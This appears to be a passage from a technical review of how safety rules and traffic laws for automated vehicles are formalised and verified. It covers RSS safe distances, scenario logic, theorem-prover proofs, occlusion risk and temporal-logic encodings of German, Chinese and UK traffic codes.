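Hasuo says the main attraction of RSS is that it turns a question about future safety into a condition on the present. A monitor needs only the current positions and speeds, not a set-based prediction. The gap minus the required minimum also serves as a safety score, which is negative when the rule is broken, much like the robustness of an STL formula.

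### Side gaps, junctions and hidden areas

The RSS rule for sideways distance assumes that both cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and sideways acceleration and braking of 1 m/s², two cars travelling side by side would each move 0.25 metres, so they need a gap of 0.5 metres plus a small margin. The margin covers the slight wobbles that every car makes, which the rule otherwise leaves out.

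Two cars can collide only if they are close both lengthwise and sideways, so a situation is dangerous only if both gaps are too small. The proper response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If the cars were already alongside each other and one drifts over, the drifting car must stop moving sideways. If one car was following the other in the same lane and gets too close, the car behind must brake.

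At junctions there is no shared lane in which to measure a gap, so RSS assigns priority to one of the routes. A car without priority must always be able to stop before it enters the other route. At 10 m/s, with the first set of values above, it must be at least 20.4 metres from that route. Traffic lights only change which route has priority, so a car with a green light must still stop for somebody stuck in the junction if it has enough room.

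The same method applies to pedestrians, with different values. For a person standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume a delay of 0.5 seconds and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², which means the person could move up to half a metre before stopping. A car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around the person.

Under RSS, the ego vehicle must allow for another vehicle in any area it can't see, such as behind a building, but it may assume that the hidden vehicle isn't travelling faster than some reasonable speed. Without this limit, a car could never pull out of a side road, because a vehicle fast enough to hit it could always be approaching unseen.

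Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if all road users follow these rules, and they define responsibility for a crash as failing to make the proper response. That definition gives a possible meaning to the UN duty that an ADS "shall not cause collisions". Under RSS, an investigator can determine from the trace who caused a crash, provided the court accepts the definition and someone has set the parameter values.

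### IEEE 2846 and the choice of values

Hasuo singles out IEEE 2846 among the standards efforts in which people have promoted RSS. The standard, published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions that a safety model for an ADS must make about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake or how long another driver might take to respond. It doesn't prescribe RSS or any other model, and it doesn't set values for the assumptions.

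Researchers use different values. Reimann, Bray and colleagues (2024), in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios*, chose theirs to match the German "half the speedometer" rule of thumb, which gives 50 metres at 100 km/h. Hasuo quotes another set from a study of how people follow other cars. The table applies the formula to each set, with both cars travelling at 20 m/s.

| Values | Response time | Acceleration | Ego braking | Braking in front | Minimum gap |
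|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| Worked example, stronger braking | 0.5 s | 2 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Quoted by Hasuo | 0.3 s | 2 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 34.1 m |
| Reimann and colleagues | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 32.0 m |

A manufacturer that picks the values also picks when its cars are to blame. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values instead, with different ones for wet roads, ice and human drivers. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, explains why physics alone can't settle them. RSS separates acceptable, assertive driving from unacceptable, aggressive driving, and where that line falls depends on the society. Leaving a gap that is normal in one city would seem timid in another. The UN regulations of 2026 don't supply the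 values, so for now the manufacturer has to defend its choice in the safety case.

### Time to collision and headway

Engineers often use simpler measures. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, which is the time until impact if neither car changes speed. Headway is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. A requirement could be "time to collision never below 4 seconds" or "headway never below 2 seconds".

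These measures need fewer assumptions than RSS, but they miss different dangers. In the table, the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 m/s and the RSS gap uses the first set of values above.

| Situation | Time to collision | Headway | Minimum gap under RSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m behind a car at 20 m/s | None, gap not closing | 0.5 s | 40.4 m |
| 50 m behind a car at 10 m/s | 5 s | 2.5 s | 59.1 m |
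| 30 m behind a car at 25 m/s | None, gap growing | 1.5 s | 26.3 m |

In the first situation, the ego vehicle is tailgating, but time to collision indicates no danger. The second situation passes both simple measures, although the ego vehicle could not stop in time if the slow car braked hard. The third fails the headway rule but satisfies RSS, because the car in front is pulling away. Headway doesn't include the other car's speed, and time to collision assumes that speed stays constant.

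### Finding dangerous situations in recorded traffic

Reimann and colleagues used the RSS distance to turn part of ISO 34502 into STL. This international standard sets out how to evaluate an ADS with test scenarios. Its 24 motorway scenarios for disturbances by other traffic each combine one of three kinds of road (main carriageway, merge or exit), one of two behaviours of the ego vehicle (keeping its lane or changing it) and one of four behaviours of another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, speeding up or slowing down). The standard describes these scenarios in words and pictures.

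All 24 formulas share one definition of danger, which is that the lengthwise and sideways gaps are both below the RSS minimum. In simplified form, the formula for a cut-in while the ego vehicle keeps its lane is:

G≤0.6s (no danger) ∧ (ego keeps lane U danger) ∧ other vehicle in another lane ∧ F (danger ∧ F≤d (other vehicle ahead in ego's lane))

The formula describes a scenario in which nothing is wrong for the first 0.6 seconds, the ego vehicle stays in its lane until danger arises, and the other vehicle arrives in front of it at that moment or within a short time d. It relies on "eventually" more than "always" because it is used to find an event rather than to set a rule.

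It is easy to make mistakes when writing such formulas. An early definition of danger was so loose that it also covered vehicles too far apart to matter to each other. Reimann and colleagues found this with a program that generates example traces satisfying a formula, so that whoever wrote the formula can check whether the traces look right.

They tested only seven of the scenarios on drone recordings of German motorways, because the recordings had no merges or exits and the software couldn't handle the scenario with three cars. Of the 32,398 traces in which a pair of cars started out safe and then got into danger, 74% matched a strict reading of the standard. The rest failed to match mainly because the standard defines "acceleration" and "deceleration" by whether the other vehicle is faster or slower than the ego vehicle. When the formulas also accepted a vehicle that was actually speeding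 up or braking, the share rose to 93%, and looser conditions on the vehicles' positions raised it to 96%.

These percentages measure how completely the scenarios cover the situations that are dangerous by the RSS definition. They don't show that those situations were actually dangerous, because the traces were selected using the same RSS distance. Reimann and colleagues also report 100% precision, meaning no false alarms, but that follows from the definitions.

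Earlier work on the same recordings shows how much the number of dangerous cut-ins depends on the measure. Schneider and colleagues found 144 using a 4-second limit on time to collision, and 7,219 using a 2-second limit on headway. The RSS version gives 9,364, partly because it defines cut-ins more broadly and includes vehicles that move in behind the ego vehicle. Under the strict definition, it gives 4,091. A regulator who asked how often an ADS gets into dangerous cut-ins could therefore receive answers that differ by a factor of more than 60.

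### The reference drivers in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, the lane-keeping rule, bans only "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. For some situations, it uses a model of a careful human driver to decide which collisions are preventable. If the model driver would have avoided the crash, the automated driving system must avoid it too.

In one of these models, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and the braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s². If the other car is 10 m/s slower and keeps its speed, this driver needs a gap of about 21 metres when noticing the cut-in to avoid a crash. A crash is therefore classed as unpreventable if the other car cuts in 15 metres ahead, but as a failure of the ADS if it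 cuts in 25 metres ahead. A second model uses fuzzy logic to represent a driver who anticipates danger and brakes gently before it becomes acute.

RSS would require 59.1 metres in the same situation, with the ego vehicle at 20 m/s, because it allows for the slower car braking to a standstill. Under RSS, a cut-in closer than this is the other driver's fault, although the ego vehicle must still evade the crash if it can. The reference driver is used instead to decide which crashes the ADS must avoid.

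A model driver is easier to explain to the public than a set of braking limits, but someone still has to choose its reaction time. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) say that what a safe and competent driver could prevent is an important research topic. They cite a method in which expert assessors ride with human drivers and record their opinion of the driving, and researchers turn those opinions into acceptable ranges. So far there is a proof of concept for following distance on motorways, and extending it to all the situations and driving cultures of Europe would take much more work.

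### Machine-checked proofs

The original RSS proofs are pen-and-paper mathematics, and Hasuo warned in 2022 that such proofs could easily contain mistakes when the scenarios are complicated. In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), Strauss and Mitsch checked the following-distance rule with KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for differential dynamic logic. A program in this logic can combine decisions, such as "brake", with differential equations for the resulting motion, and a formula can state that every possible run of the program avoids collisions.

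Their program repeats a loop in which each car picks any acceleration that RSS allows, and both then move. The proof depends on an invariant, a statement that stays true however often the loop repeats:

x + v² / (2b) ≤ y + w² / (2B)

Here x and y are the positions of the ego vehicle and the car in front. In words, the ego vehicle would never stop, under moderate braking, beyond the point where the car in front would stop under its hardest braking. The prover checks that the statement is true at the start, that it rules out a collision, and that one pass through the loop can't make it false.

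In the worked example, the ego vehicle would stop after 50 metres and the car in front at 65.4 metres, which leaves 15.4 metres to spare. If the ego vehicle accelerates for half a second before braking, it stops at exactly 65.4 metres. The minimum gap is therefore the smallest one that keeps the invariant true through the response time.

Because the speeds and braking limits remain symbols, one proof covers every car and every value, whereas online verification needs a new proof for each situation the vehicle encounters. Strauss and Mitsch also translated the verified model into Python in a way that preserves the proof, and derived monitors that check whether a simulated car's motion still matches the model.

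Selvaraj and colleagues used the same prover on a controller for driving within a lane. Their requirement is more general than a following distance. The vehicle must not exceed a critical speed at or beyond a critical position, which could be a stop line or the back of another car. They proved five versions of the controller and found that subtle changes in its decision logic created dangerous edge cases, which a set of tests could easily miss.

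A second logic, dFHL, was built for RSS and extends a classic method for proving programs correct. Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of Automated Driving*, explain it with the one-lane example. A statement in the logic has five parts:

- the assumption: the car in front never reverses or brakes too hard
- the precondition: the gap is larger than the RSS minimum
- the program: accelerate for the response time, then brake until stationary
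- the postcondition: the ego vehicle has stopped
- the guarantee: the ego vehicle stays behind the other car throughout

The postcondition lets a proof cover reaching a goal as well as avoiding a crash. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a rule derived this way for an emergency stop on the hard shoulder, where the ego vehicle has to cross lanes of traffic and stop at a particular place. Braking in the middle lane would avoid the car ahead but not reach the goal. The researchers split the manoeuvre into simpler pieces, proved a rule for each and combined them. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) applies the logic to a junction.

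Every new scenario needs its own rule and proof, and Hasuo concedes that the number of scenarios is huge, but argues that an incomplete collection of rules is still useful. Like the vehicles with a backup safety controller described earlier, an ADS can switch to the proper response whenever a proved condition is about to fail. This protects it in the scenarios that the rules cover and leaves it no worse off in the others. That seems right as engineering advice, but a manufacturer that followed it couldn't claim to have proved that its ADS avoids collisions throughout its ODD.

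### Worst cases and probabilities

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue for proving safety partly because demonstrating it statistically would take too long. They want a rate of one fatality per billion hours of driving, a thousand times lower than their estimate for human drivers. Showing this by test driving would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

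A worst-case proof still needs statistics, because it holds only as long as other people stay within the assumed limits. If one car in 10,000 can brake harder than B, the proof doesn't guarantee safety behind that car, and only data can show how common such cars are. However, the proof makes the statistical question easier, because researchers can measure how hard cars brake in ordinary traffic without the ADS, and the measurements stay valid when the ADS software changes.

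The alternative is to limit the probability of harm directly. This lets a vehicle drive less cautiously by ignoring remote possibilities, but it requires a model of how likely each behaviour is, and rare behaviour is the hardest to model.

### Hidden road users

The difference matters most where the vehicle's view is blocked. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, point out that it can be impossible to guarantee safety against everything that might be hidden. A car at a blind junction might be unable to move until its sensors had covered the entire hidden area.

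They let the designer choose a tolerable risk ε instead. At each moment the vehicle estimates Ψ, the probability that it will keep its minimum distance from all pedestrians over the next stretch of driving, given only what it can see. It does this by simulating many drives in which it proceeds normally until a pedestrian appears and then brakes hard, and counting how many end safely. It must then choose an action for which the expected rate of change of Ψ is at least

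−α (Ψ − (1 − ε))

This condition has the same form as the one for a control barrier function, with the safety probability in place of the remaining distance. The vehicle may take some risk when Ψ is well above 1 − ε, but must act to raise Ψ when it falls below 1 − ε. Wang and colleagues prove that meeting this condition keeps the probability of staying safe at or above 1 − ε. In the CARLA simulator, their method balanced safety and progress better than the existing techniques they compared it with.

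The guarantee depends on the pedestrian model used in the simulations. It also permits some failures by design. A car that passed 100 blind corners a day with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 at each could come too close to somebody about once every 100 days. That might be acceptable if "too close" means within a metre, but not if it means contact.

RSS deals with hidden pedestrians by making assumptions about how they will move. For a child behind a parked car, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that the ego vehicle may assume the child won't run into its path. If a child does run out 10 metres ahead, a car that responds in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in 8.5 metres from 30 km/h, but from 50 km/h it would hit the child at about 43 km/h. A careful driver would therefore slow down on a street full of parked cars. RSS can require the same only if a regulator raises the maximum speed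 at which a hidden pedestrian is assumed to emerge on such streets.

### Blameless but not safe

This is part of a wider objection that RSS specifies when a vehicle is not at fault rather than when people are safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light at a crossing while a car approaches on green. The car may keep its normal speed, and if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop, the car isn't responsible.

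A crash can also be nobody's responsibility. Suppose the ego vehicle follows another car at a safe distance, and that car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stationary one. The ego vehicle can't stop in time and hits the stationary car. It was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own safe distance, and the car that swerved wasn't involved in the crash. The theorem that no collisions occur still holds, because it applies only when everybody complies, and the swerving driver wasn't keeping a safe distance.

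The defence is the fifth rule, which requires the ego vehicle to evade a crash when another road user fails to respond properly, provided it can do so without endangering someone else. A compliant car therefore can't simply drive into a person who has made a mistake. But the duty begins only once the situation has become dangerous, and by then the car may be going too fast to avoid a crash.

*Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 amendment to German law that requires automated vehicles to have an accident-prevention system designed to avoid and reduce damage, whoever is at fault. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must give human life the highest priority, and it may not weigh people by personal characteristics. To apply this rule, a vehicle has to work out whether it can still avoid a collision.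 If it decides too early that it can't, it will brace for an impact that it could have steered around, and if it decides too late, it loses time in which it could have reduced the harm.

RSS works best as a minimum requirement. A vehicle that breaks the RSS rules is at fault, as long as their parameter values are reasonable. The UN standard of a competent and careful driver also covers how fast a vehicle passes a row of parked cars. To specify that speed, an engineer needs either stricter assumptions about people hidden behind the cars or an explicit limit on risk.

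## How are traffic rules turned into formulas a computer can check?

RSS is a model of careful driving. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff point out in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* that it has no legal basis because its rules don't come from any national code. The UN duty to comply with traffic rules refers to these national codes, which lawmakers wrote for people to read. Before a computer can check a drive against them, somebody has to translate the text into predicates, numbers and temporal operators.

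### From statute to formula

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (StVO) requires a driver behind another vehicle to stay, "as a rule", far enough back to stop safely even if that vehicle suddenly slows down or stops. The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that many countries use as a basis for their own codes, contains a similar duty. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, 2020) turns the duty into a formula of metric temporal logic (MTL) in four steps.

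They first collected the legal sources. For their whole set of rules, these included court decisions and a legal commentary as well as the two codes. They then rewrote the rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it before it was translated into logic. In their version, the ego vehicle must keep a safe distance from every vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too small, the ego vehicle has a fixed time to restore it. The StVO sentence doesn't mention cutting in, and its only hint of an exception is the phrase "as a rule".

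The third step was to define the predicates:

- **Same lane:** both vehicles occupy part of the same lane. A car straddling a line is in two lanes at once.
- **In front:** the other vehicle's rear bumper is ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper.
- **Cutting in:** the other vehicle is across a lane line, partly in the ego vehicle's lane and pointing towards it.
- **Safe distance:** the gap is larger than v² / (2b) − w² / (2B) + v·t.

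The last definition is the RSS distance with the same symbols, except that b is now the ego vehicle's hardest braking, t is its reaction time, and the formula omits any acceleration before it brakes. Maierhofer and colleagues set b to 10 m/s², B to 10.5 m/s² and t to 0.3 seconds.

With both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), these values require a gap of 7.0 metres. The first set of RSS values in the previous section gave 40.4 metres, and the German "half the speedometer" rule of thumb gives 36 metres. All three are estimates of a sufficient distance. The 7-metre figure assumes an automated car that reacts quickly and has excellent brakes on a dry road.

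The last step was to combine the predicates:

G (same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O≤3s (cutting in ∧ P ¬cutting in) → safe distance)

The operators O ("once") and P ("previously") refer to the past. O means that something was true at some moment, here within the last 3 seconds, and P means that it was true one time step ago. A cut-in starts when the other car is cutting in but wasn't one step earlier. The formula therefore requires a safe gap to any vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, unless that vehicle started cutting in during the last 3 seconds. A monitor evaluates the formula separately for each vehicle within sensor range.

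### Checking the formula on a drive

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s when a car travelling at a constant 25 m/s moves into its lane 20 metres ahead. The ego vehicle then brakes gently, at 1 m/s².

| Time | Ego speed | Gap | Safe distance | Start of cut-in | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | Other car in next lane | – | – | Kept |
| 1 s | 30 m/s | 20.0 m | 24.2 m | Now | Kept |
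| 2 s | 29 m/s | 15.5 m | 21.0 m | 1 s ago | Kept |
| 3 s | 28 m/s | 12.0 m | 17.8 m | 2 s ago | Kept |
| 4 s | 27 m/s | 9.5 m | 14.8 m | 3 s ago | Kept |
| 5 s | 26 m/s | 8.0 m | 11.8 m | 4 s ago | Broken |
| 6 s | 25 m/s | 7.5 m | 9.0 m | 5 s ago | Broken |

The gap is too small from the moment the other car enters the lane, but the exception covers the ego vehicle until the fourth second. At the fifth second, the gap is still nearly 4 metres too short, so the whole drive breaks the rule. If the ego vehicle had braked at 2 m/s², the gap at the third second would have been 14 metres, more than the required 11.8 metres, and the drive would have complied.

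The exception also has a weakness. If the other car wobbles while crossing the line and briefly points away from the ego vehicle's lane, "cutting in" becomes false and then true again. The formula treats this as a new cut-in and gives the ego vehicle another 3 seconds. Noise in the measured heading could have the same effect.

### The main sets of formalised rules

Albert Rizaldi and colleagues in Munich did much of the groundwork. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020), Rizaldi and Althoff first wrote parts of the Vienna Convention in higher-order logic. Rizaldi's team then used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove a definition of the safe distance correct, and included that definition in an LTL formula for overtaking under the German traffic code. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction,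 and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) reports that the team also verified the monitoring logic, so that a bug can't make the checker miss a violation.

Rizaldi's team separated codification, which fixes the logical structure of a rule, from concretisation, which defines its predicates. Concretisation defines "sufficient" using assumptions about braking, and a proof can't establish that a court would accept that definition.

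Esterle and colleagues covered dual carriageways, including overtaking, lane changes and the "zipper merge", in which cars from an ending lane and a continuing lane take turns. Their zipper formula requires that the car directly ahead of the ego vehicle before the merging point is not directly ahead of it afterwards, because a car from the ending lane should have merged between them. They also found a contradiction in the StVO, which gives traffic on the main carriageway the right of way without making an exception for the zipper merge.

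The motorway set by Maierhofer and colleagues has nine rules, ranging from safe distance and speed to leaving a corridor for emergency vehicles in a traffic jam. The later intersection set covers junctions with traffic lights, with signs, and with neither. Junctions matter because right-of-way mistakes caused 17.6% of car accidents in Germany in 2019, and turning, reversing and joining traffic caused another 18.9%, compared with 16.1% for keeping too small a distance. The intersection rules assume an unobstructed view and leave out pedestrians and cyclists, so they don't cover some of the most dangerous encounters.

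Temporal logic describes when things happen and leaves the predicates to describe where. Spatial logics put the road layout into the formula itself. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (Schwammberger and Alves, 2021) applies one to three junction rules from the UK Highway Code. A formula in this logic lists what is on the lane in order, for example "space occupied by car A, then free space, then a stop sign". The paper defines a safe gap at a junction as free space at least as long as the car. This definition ignores how fast other traffic is approaching, so a separate check detects overlaps with the paths other vehicles have claimed.

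*Traffic Scenario Logic* (Wang, Xu and Ji, 2024) traces this family of logics from a 2011 version for one-way motorways to later versions for simplified junctions. It criticises these versions for dividing roads into segments or grid cells, which can hide the order of two vehicles in the same cell. The paper's own logic works with standard digital road maps, but it also excludes pedestrians.

### What is a reasonable speed?

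Traffic codes often use terms like "reasonable", "sufficient" and "substantially". Sometimes a court has supplied a number. The StVO allows overtaking only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle's, and German courts have set the minimum difference for lorries at 10 km/h. Esterle and colleagues found no figure for cars, so they used 10 km/h for them too.

More often, the engineer has to choose how to interpret a rule. The StVO requires drivers to travel only at a speed that keeps them in constant control. For visibility, Maierhofer and colleagues interpret this as a speed from which the car can stop within its sensor range. With a sensor range of 200 metres and their assumptions about braking, the limit is 50 m/s, or 180 km/h. Few people would call that reasonable in heavy rain, when the assumed sensor range and braking would both have to be lower.

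Their rule against impeding traffic is also loose. A car with no slow vehicle ahead breaks it only by driving at least 15 m/s (54 km/h) below the speed it could drive. Where the limit is 120 km/h, a car could therefore comply while driving at 70 km/h.

In *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles* (*Nature Communications*, 2024), Yu, Zhao and colleagues take the numbers in their formulas from how people drive. They found 25 articles of China's traffic regulations that concern driving motor vehicles and split them into 93 items. Some contain exact limits, such as a minimum following distance of 50 metres on motorways at speeds below 100 km/h. Others are vague. For example, a driver changing lanes must not "impede" vehicles in the other lane, and a turning driver must not "interfere" with those going straight.

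For the vague articles, Yu and colleagues use two principles. "No Crashes" means that the manoeuvre must leave enough room to avoid a collision, and "No Changes" means that it must not force anyone else to brake or steer noticeably. They count a vehicle as disturbed if it slows by more than 0.7 m/s² or leaves the part of the lane where drivers normally wander. Recorded traffic then gave them these thresholds:

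- A car may spend up to 6 seconds on a lane line, because 99% of recorded lane changes took no longer.
- A car turning left in front of oncoming traffic must reach the crossing point at least 3.4 seconds before the oncoming car.
- A car changing lanes needs a gap to the car behind of 13.6 metres plus 3.4 metres for every m/s by which that car is faster, up to 50 metres. If the car behind is 5 m/s faster, the gap must be 30.6 metres.

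The lane-change threshold is less reliable than its precise value suggests. Yu and colleagues tuned it on 767 lane changes, 33 of which clearly interfered with the car behind. It missed 8 of these and raised 160 false alarms, so most of the lane changes it flagged were false alarms. The threshold doesn't seem ready for government use, where Yu and colleagues argue that a monitor should have few false alarms because drivers won't accept penalties for behaviour that most people consider normal.

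The monitor checks each legal article only while that article's trigger is active, such as when the car's outline touches a lane line. Each check took about 1.3 milliseconds in an automated lorry on a test site, where three types of violation were staged. The monitor checks only what the vehicle has already done, so it can document an offence but can't prevent one unless it also receives the planned trajectory.

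### How often do people break the formalised rules?

Researchers have run their formulas on recordings of ordinary drivers, mostly drone footage. The percentages in the table have different denominators, so they are not directly comparable.

| Study and place | Rule | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Maierhofer and colleagues, German motorways | Safe distance | 37.1% of vehicles |
| | Speed limits | 22.1% of vehicles |
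| | Unnecessary braking | 5.1% of vehicles |
| | At least one of eight rules | 63.4% of vehicles |
| Esterle and colleagues, merging areas | Safe distance | About 8% of the time in Germany, 4% in China |
| | Safe gap behind when changing lanes | About a quarter of lane changes |
| | Zipper merge | About 1% of vehicles in Germany, over 2% in China |
| Yu and colleagues, Chinese motorways | Speed limits, including minimum speeds | 95.1% of cases checked |
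| | Following distance of 50 m | 84.5% |
| | Gap to the car behind when changing lanes | 18.9% |
| Yu and colleagues, Chinese junctions | Driving through a red light | 4.2% |
| | Right of way when turning | 1.9% |

Maierhofer and colleagues tested more than 2,500 vehicles, each for only a few seconds. The safe distance they require is so short that a car driving at a steady speed would have to tailgate extremely closely to violate it. Many of the violations therefore probably come from cars closing in on slower ones before overtaking. The speed rule includes the German limit of 80 km/h for lorries, so some of the speeding vehicles may be lorries driving slightly above it.

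At most about 2% of vehicles broke more than one rule, because the violation rates for the individual rules add up to 65.3% and 63.4% of vehicles broke at least one. Most of the violations therefore don't come from a small group of reckless drivers.

Three of the eight rules had no violations, but this provides little information about drivers because nobody in the recordings stopped, reversed or got into a jam that required an emergency corridor. Maierhofer and colleagues conclude only that the formulas for these rules didn't raise false alarms.

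Esterle and colleagues used the recordings partly to debug their predicates, because a violation rate near 100% probably indicates an error in the formula. They found more violations of the safe distance than Rizaldi's team had, and attribute the difference to their inclusion of a one-second reaction time. The Chinese drivers also overtook with too small a speed advantage much more often than the German ones. Esterle and colleagues don't conclude that the Chinese drivers were worse, since the law, the local idea of a "substantial" difference or the traffic itself could explain the gap. They left that question to later work.

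The formula behind the 95% in Yu and colleagues' results matches the text of the law, although by the same principle that figure should be a sign of a faulty formula. One of the recorded cars was driving at 55.5 km/h in a lane with a minimum speed of 100 km/h, 19.7 metres behind the car in front. Yu and colleagues explain that the roads were congested, so most drivers couldn't reach the minimum speed or keep 50 metres apart. A formula has to state that a minimum speed doesn't apply in a traffic jam, which people understand without being told.

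The 18.9% figure for lane changes is less reliable because false alarms on the tuning data came to about 21% of the lane changes. Most of these "violations" may have been harmless too.

### Exceptions

The usual way to handle an exception is to add it to the rule's condition. For Germany's ban on passing on the right, Esterle and colleagues start with "always, don't pass on the right". They then add conditions that exempt cars in exit lanes, acceleration lanes or dense traffic, and cars in built-up areas unless they are on a motorway. They define dense traffic as at least eight vehicles within 20 metres.

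A long condition is easy to get wrong. The last part should be "and (not in a built-up area, or on a motorway)". Without the brackets, "and" is evaluated before "or" under the standard order of operations, so being on a motorway is enough to satisfy the whole condition. The ban would then apply on every motorway, even in dense traffic.

Manas and Paschke (2022), in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, arrange exceptions in layers above a base rule. They distinguish an exception, where a rule doesn't apply or another rule overrides it, from a violation, where the driver disobeys a rule that does apply. For example, the base rule could be "do not cross a solid line", with an exception for carefully passing a broken-down vehicle. A monitor built this way can record both that the car crossed the line and that it was allowed to, which an investigator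 would want to know.

Defeasible deontic logic is closer to how lawyers reason. It is "deontic" because it has operators for obligation, prohibition and permission, and "defeasible" because new information can overturn a conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) reports that Bhuiyan used this logic to model the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, and tested the model on simulated overtaking.

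Traffic in Queensland keeps to the left, so the default rule is that drivers must not overtake on the left. A second rule permits it when the vehicle ahead is signalling and turning right. If both rules apply, a stated priority makes the permission override the ban. Another exception can be added with a new rule and a priority, without changing the old rules, but this kind of logic has no built-in way to represent time. Chan, Li and colleagues, in *Formalise Regulations for Autonomous Vehicles with Right-Open Temporal Deontic Defeasible Logic*, use a version that includes time. They also let an obligation name the person responsible for an act, even if someone else performs it. This could matter in a driverless car, for instance if a passenger undoes a seat belt.

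### Rules about what others intend to do

One German motorway rule protects vehicles joining from a slip road. If a vehicle ahead is about to enter the main carriageway, the ego vehicle must not move into the rightmost lane. Because no sensor measures "about to enter", Maierhofer and colleagues replace it with "is on the slip road and eventually is on the main carriageway", which a program can check on a finished recording by looking at what happened next.

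During the drive, the rest of the recording doesn't exist yet, so the monitor must either wait for later data, by which time the ego vehicle may already have changed lanes, or rely on a prediction. The ban on moving right also uses "eventually" without a time limit. This makes little difference on recordings of a few seconds, but on an hour's drive, a car that passed a joining vehicle in the middle lane and moved right ten minutes later would break the rule.

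Rules about pedestrians are even harder to formalise. Rule 170 of the UK Highway Code gives pedestrians priority at a junction once they have started to cross. Schwammberger and Alves use a road model without pavements, so it can't represent somebody who is about to step off one. They treat a crossing pedestrian as a fixed object that is either present or absent. Under the same rule, drivers should "watch out for" other road users, but Schwammberger and Alves note that it doesn't specify where or when. They therefore check for conflicting paths whenever the car approaches a junction.

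Prediction can fill part of this gap. Manas and colleagues describe work by Gressenbuch and Althoff, who trained a neural network to predict whether another driver would soon break a rule. Its inputs include the driver's current margin before violating each formula, which shrinks quickly, for example, when a car approaches a stop line at high speed.

### Signs, officers and borders

Signs can change which priority rule applies at a junction, so a program needs a way to rank the approaches. Maierhofer and colleagues give each approach a number taken from the German traffic code (StVO). In the simplest cases, a road with a priority sign gets 4 or 5 depending on the direction of travel, a road without a sign gets 3, a road with a give-way sign gets 2 and a road with a stop sign gets 1. A right turn on red, which German law allows at some lights after stopping, gets 0. The vehicle with the higher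 number goes first. If neither road has a sign, traffic from the right has priority.

A police officer directing traffic overrides all of this, but the intersection set leaves officers out. Adding them would be easy, since every rule could begin with "if no officer is directing otherwise". It is harder to determine from camera images whether the person waving is an officer and whether the wave is meant for this car.

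Yu and colleagues argue that traffic laws around the world constrain much the same behaviour and differ mainly in their thresholds. Where only the threshold differs, as with following distance, a manufacturer could reuse the formula and change the number. Other differences are in the rule itself. Most US states allow a right turn on red after stopping, while some countries ban it, and the zipper merge is in the German traffic code but not in the Vienna Convention. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* therefore keeps the rules in a separate component from the decision-making, so that the same driving software could consult a different traffic code.

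### Can language models translate the law?

Writing formulas by hand is slow and takes expertise in both law and logic. *Knowledge Integration Strategies in Autonomous Vehicle Prediction and Planning* (Manas and Paschke, 2025) reviews attempts to automate the work with large language models. One system it covers, TR2MTL, prompts a model to reason step by step from a traffic rule to an MTL formula, which a person then reviews.

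Other systems work from the written rules without turning them into formulas. LLaDA uses local driver handbooks to produce driving instructions for an unfamiliar region. Another system searches regional traffic documents for relevant passages, then uses a language model to assess whether a planned manoeuvre complies. It can also give a reason for its result, such as a sign prohibiting right turns on red at the junction. Manas and Paschke list slow responses and invented content as its main problems. Manas, Keser and Knoll add that models may misinterpret exceptions or produce inconsistent conclusions, and that nobody can yet formally verify such a system.

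Both surveys date from 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since then. But even a translator that was right 95% of the time would get about five of the 93 Chinese items wrong. A grammar checker would reject a malformed formula, but it would accept the formula for the ban on passing on the right with its brackets missing. Finding that mistake takes a reviewer who knows the rule, or test drives already known to obey or break it.

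Some gaps come from the legal text rather than from errors in translating it. The StVO doesn't give a following distance in metres, so no model can extract one from it. If a model supplies a plausible number anyway, that number is a legal decision, even though it looks like part of the translation.

A more cautious approach uses structured English. Legal experts write each rule in a restricted vocabulary and grammar, and an ordinary program converts the rule into MTL. The same sentence always produces the same formula, so a lawyer can check the sentence instead of the logic. The experts still have to write every rule, although a language model could produce first drafts.

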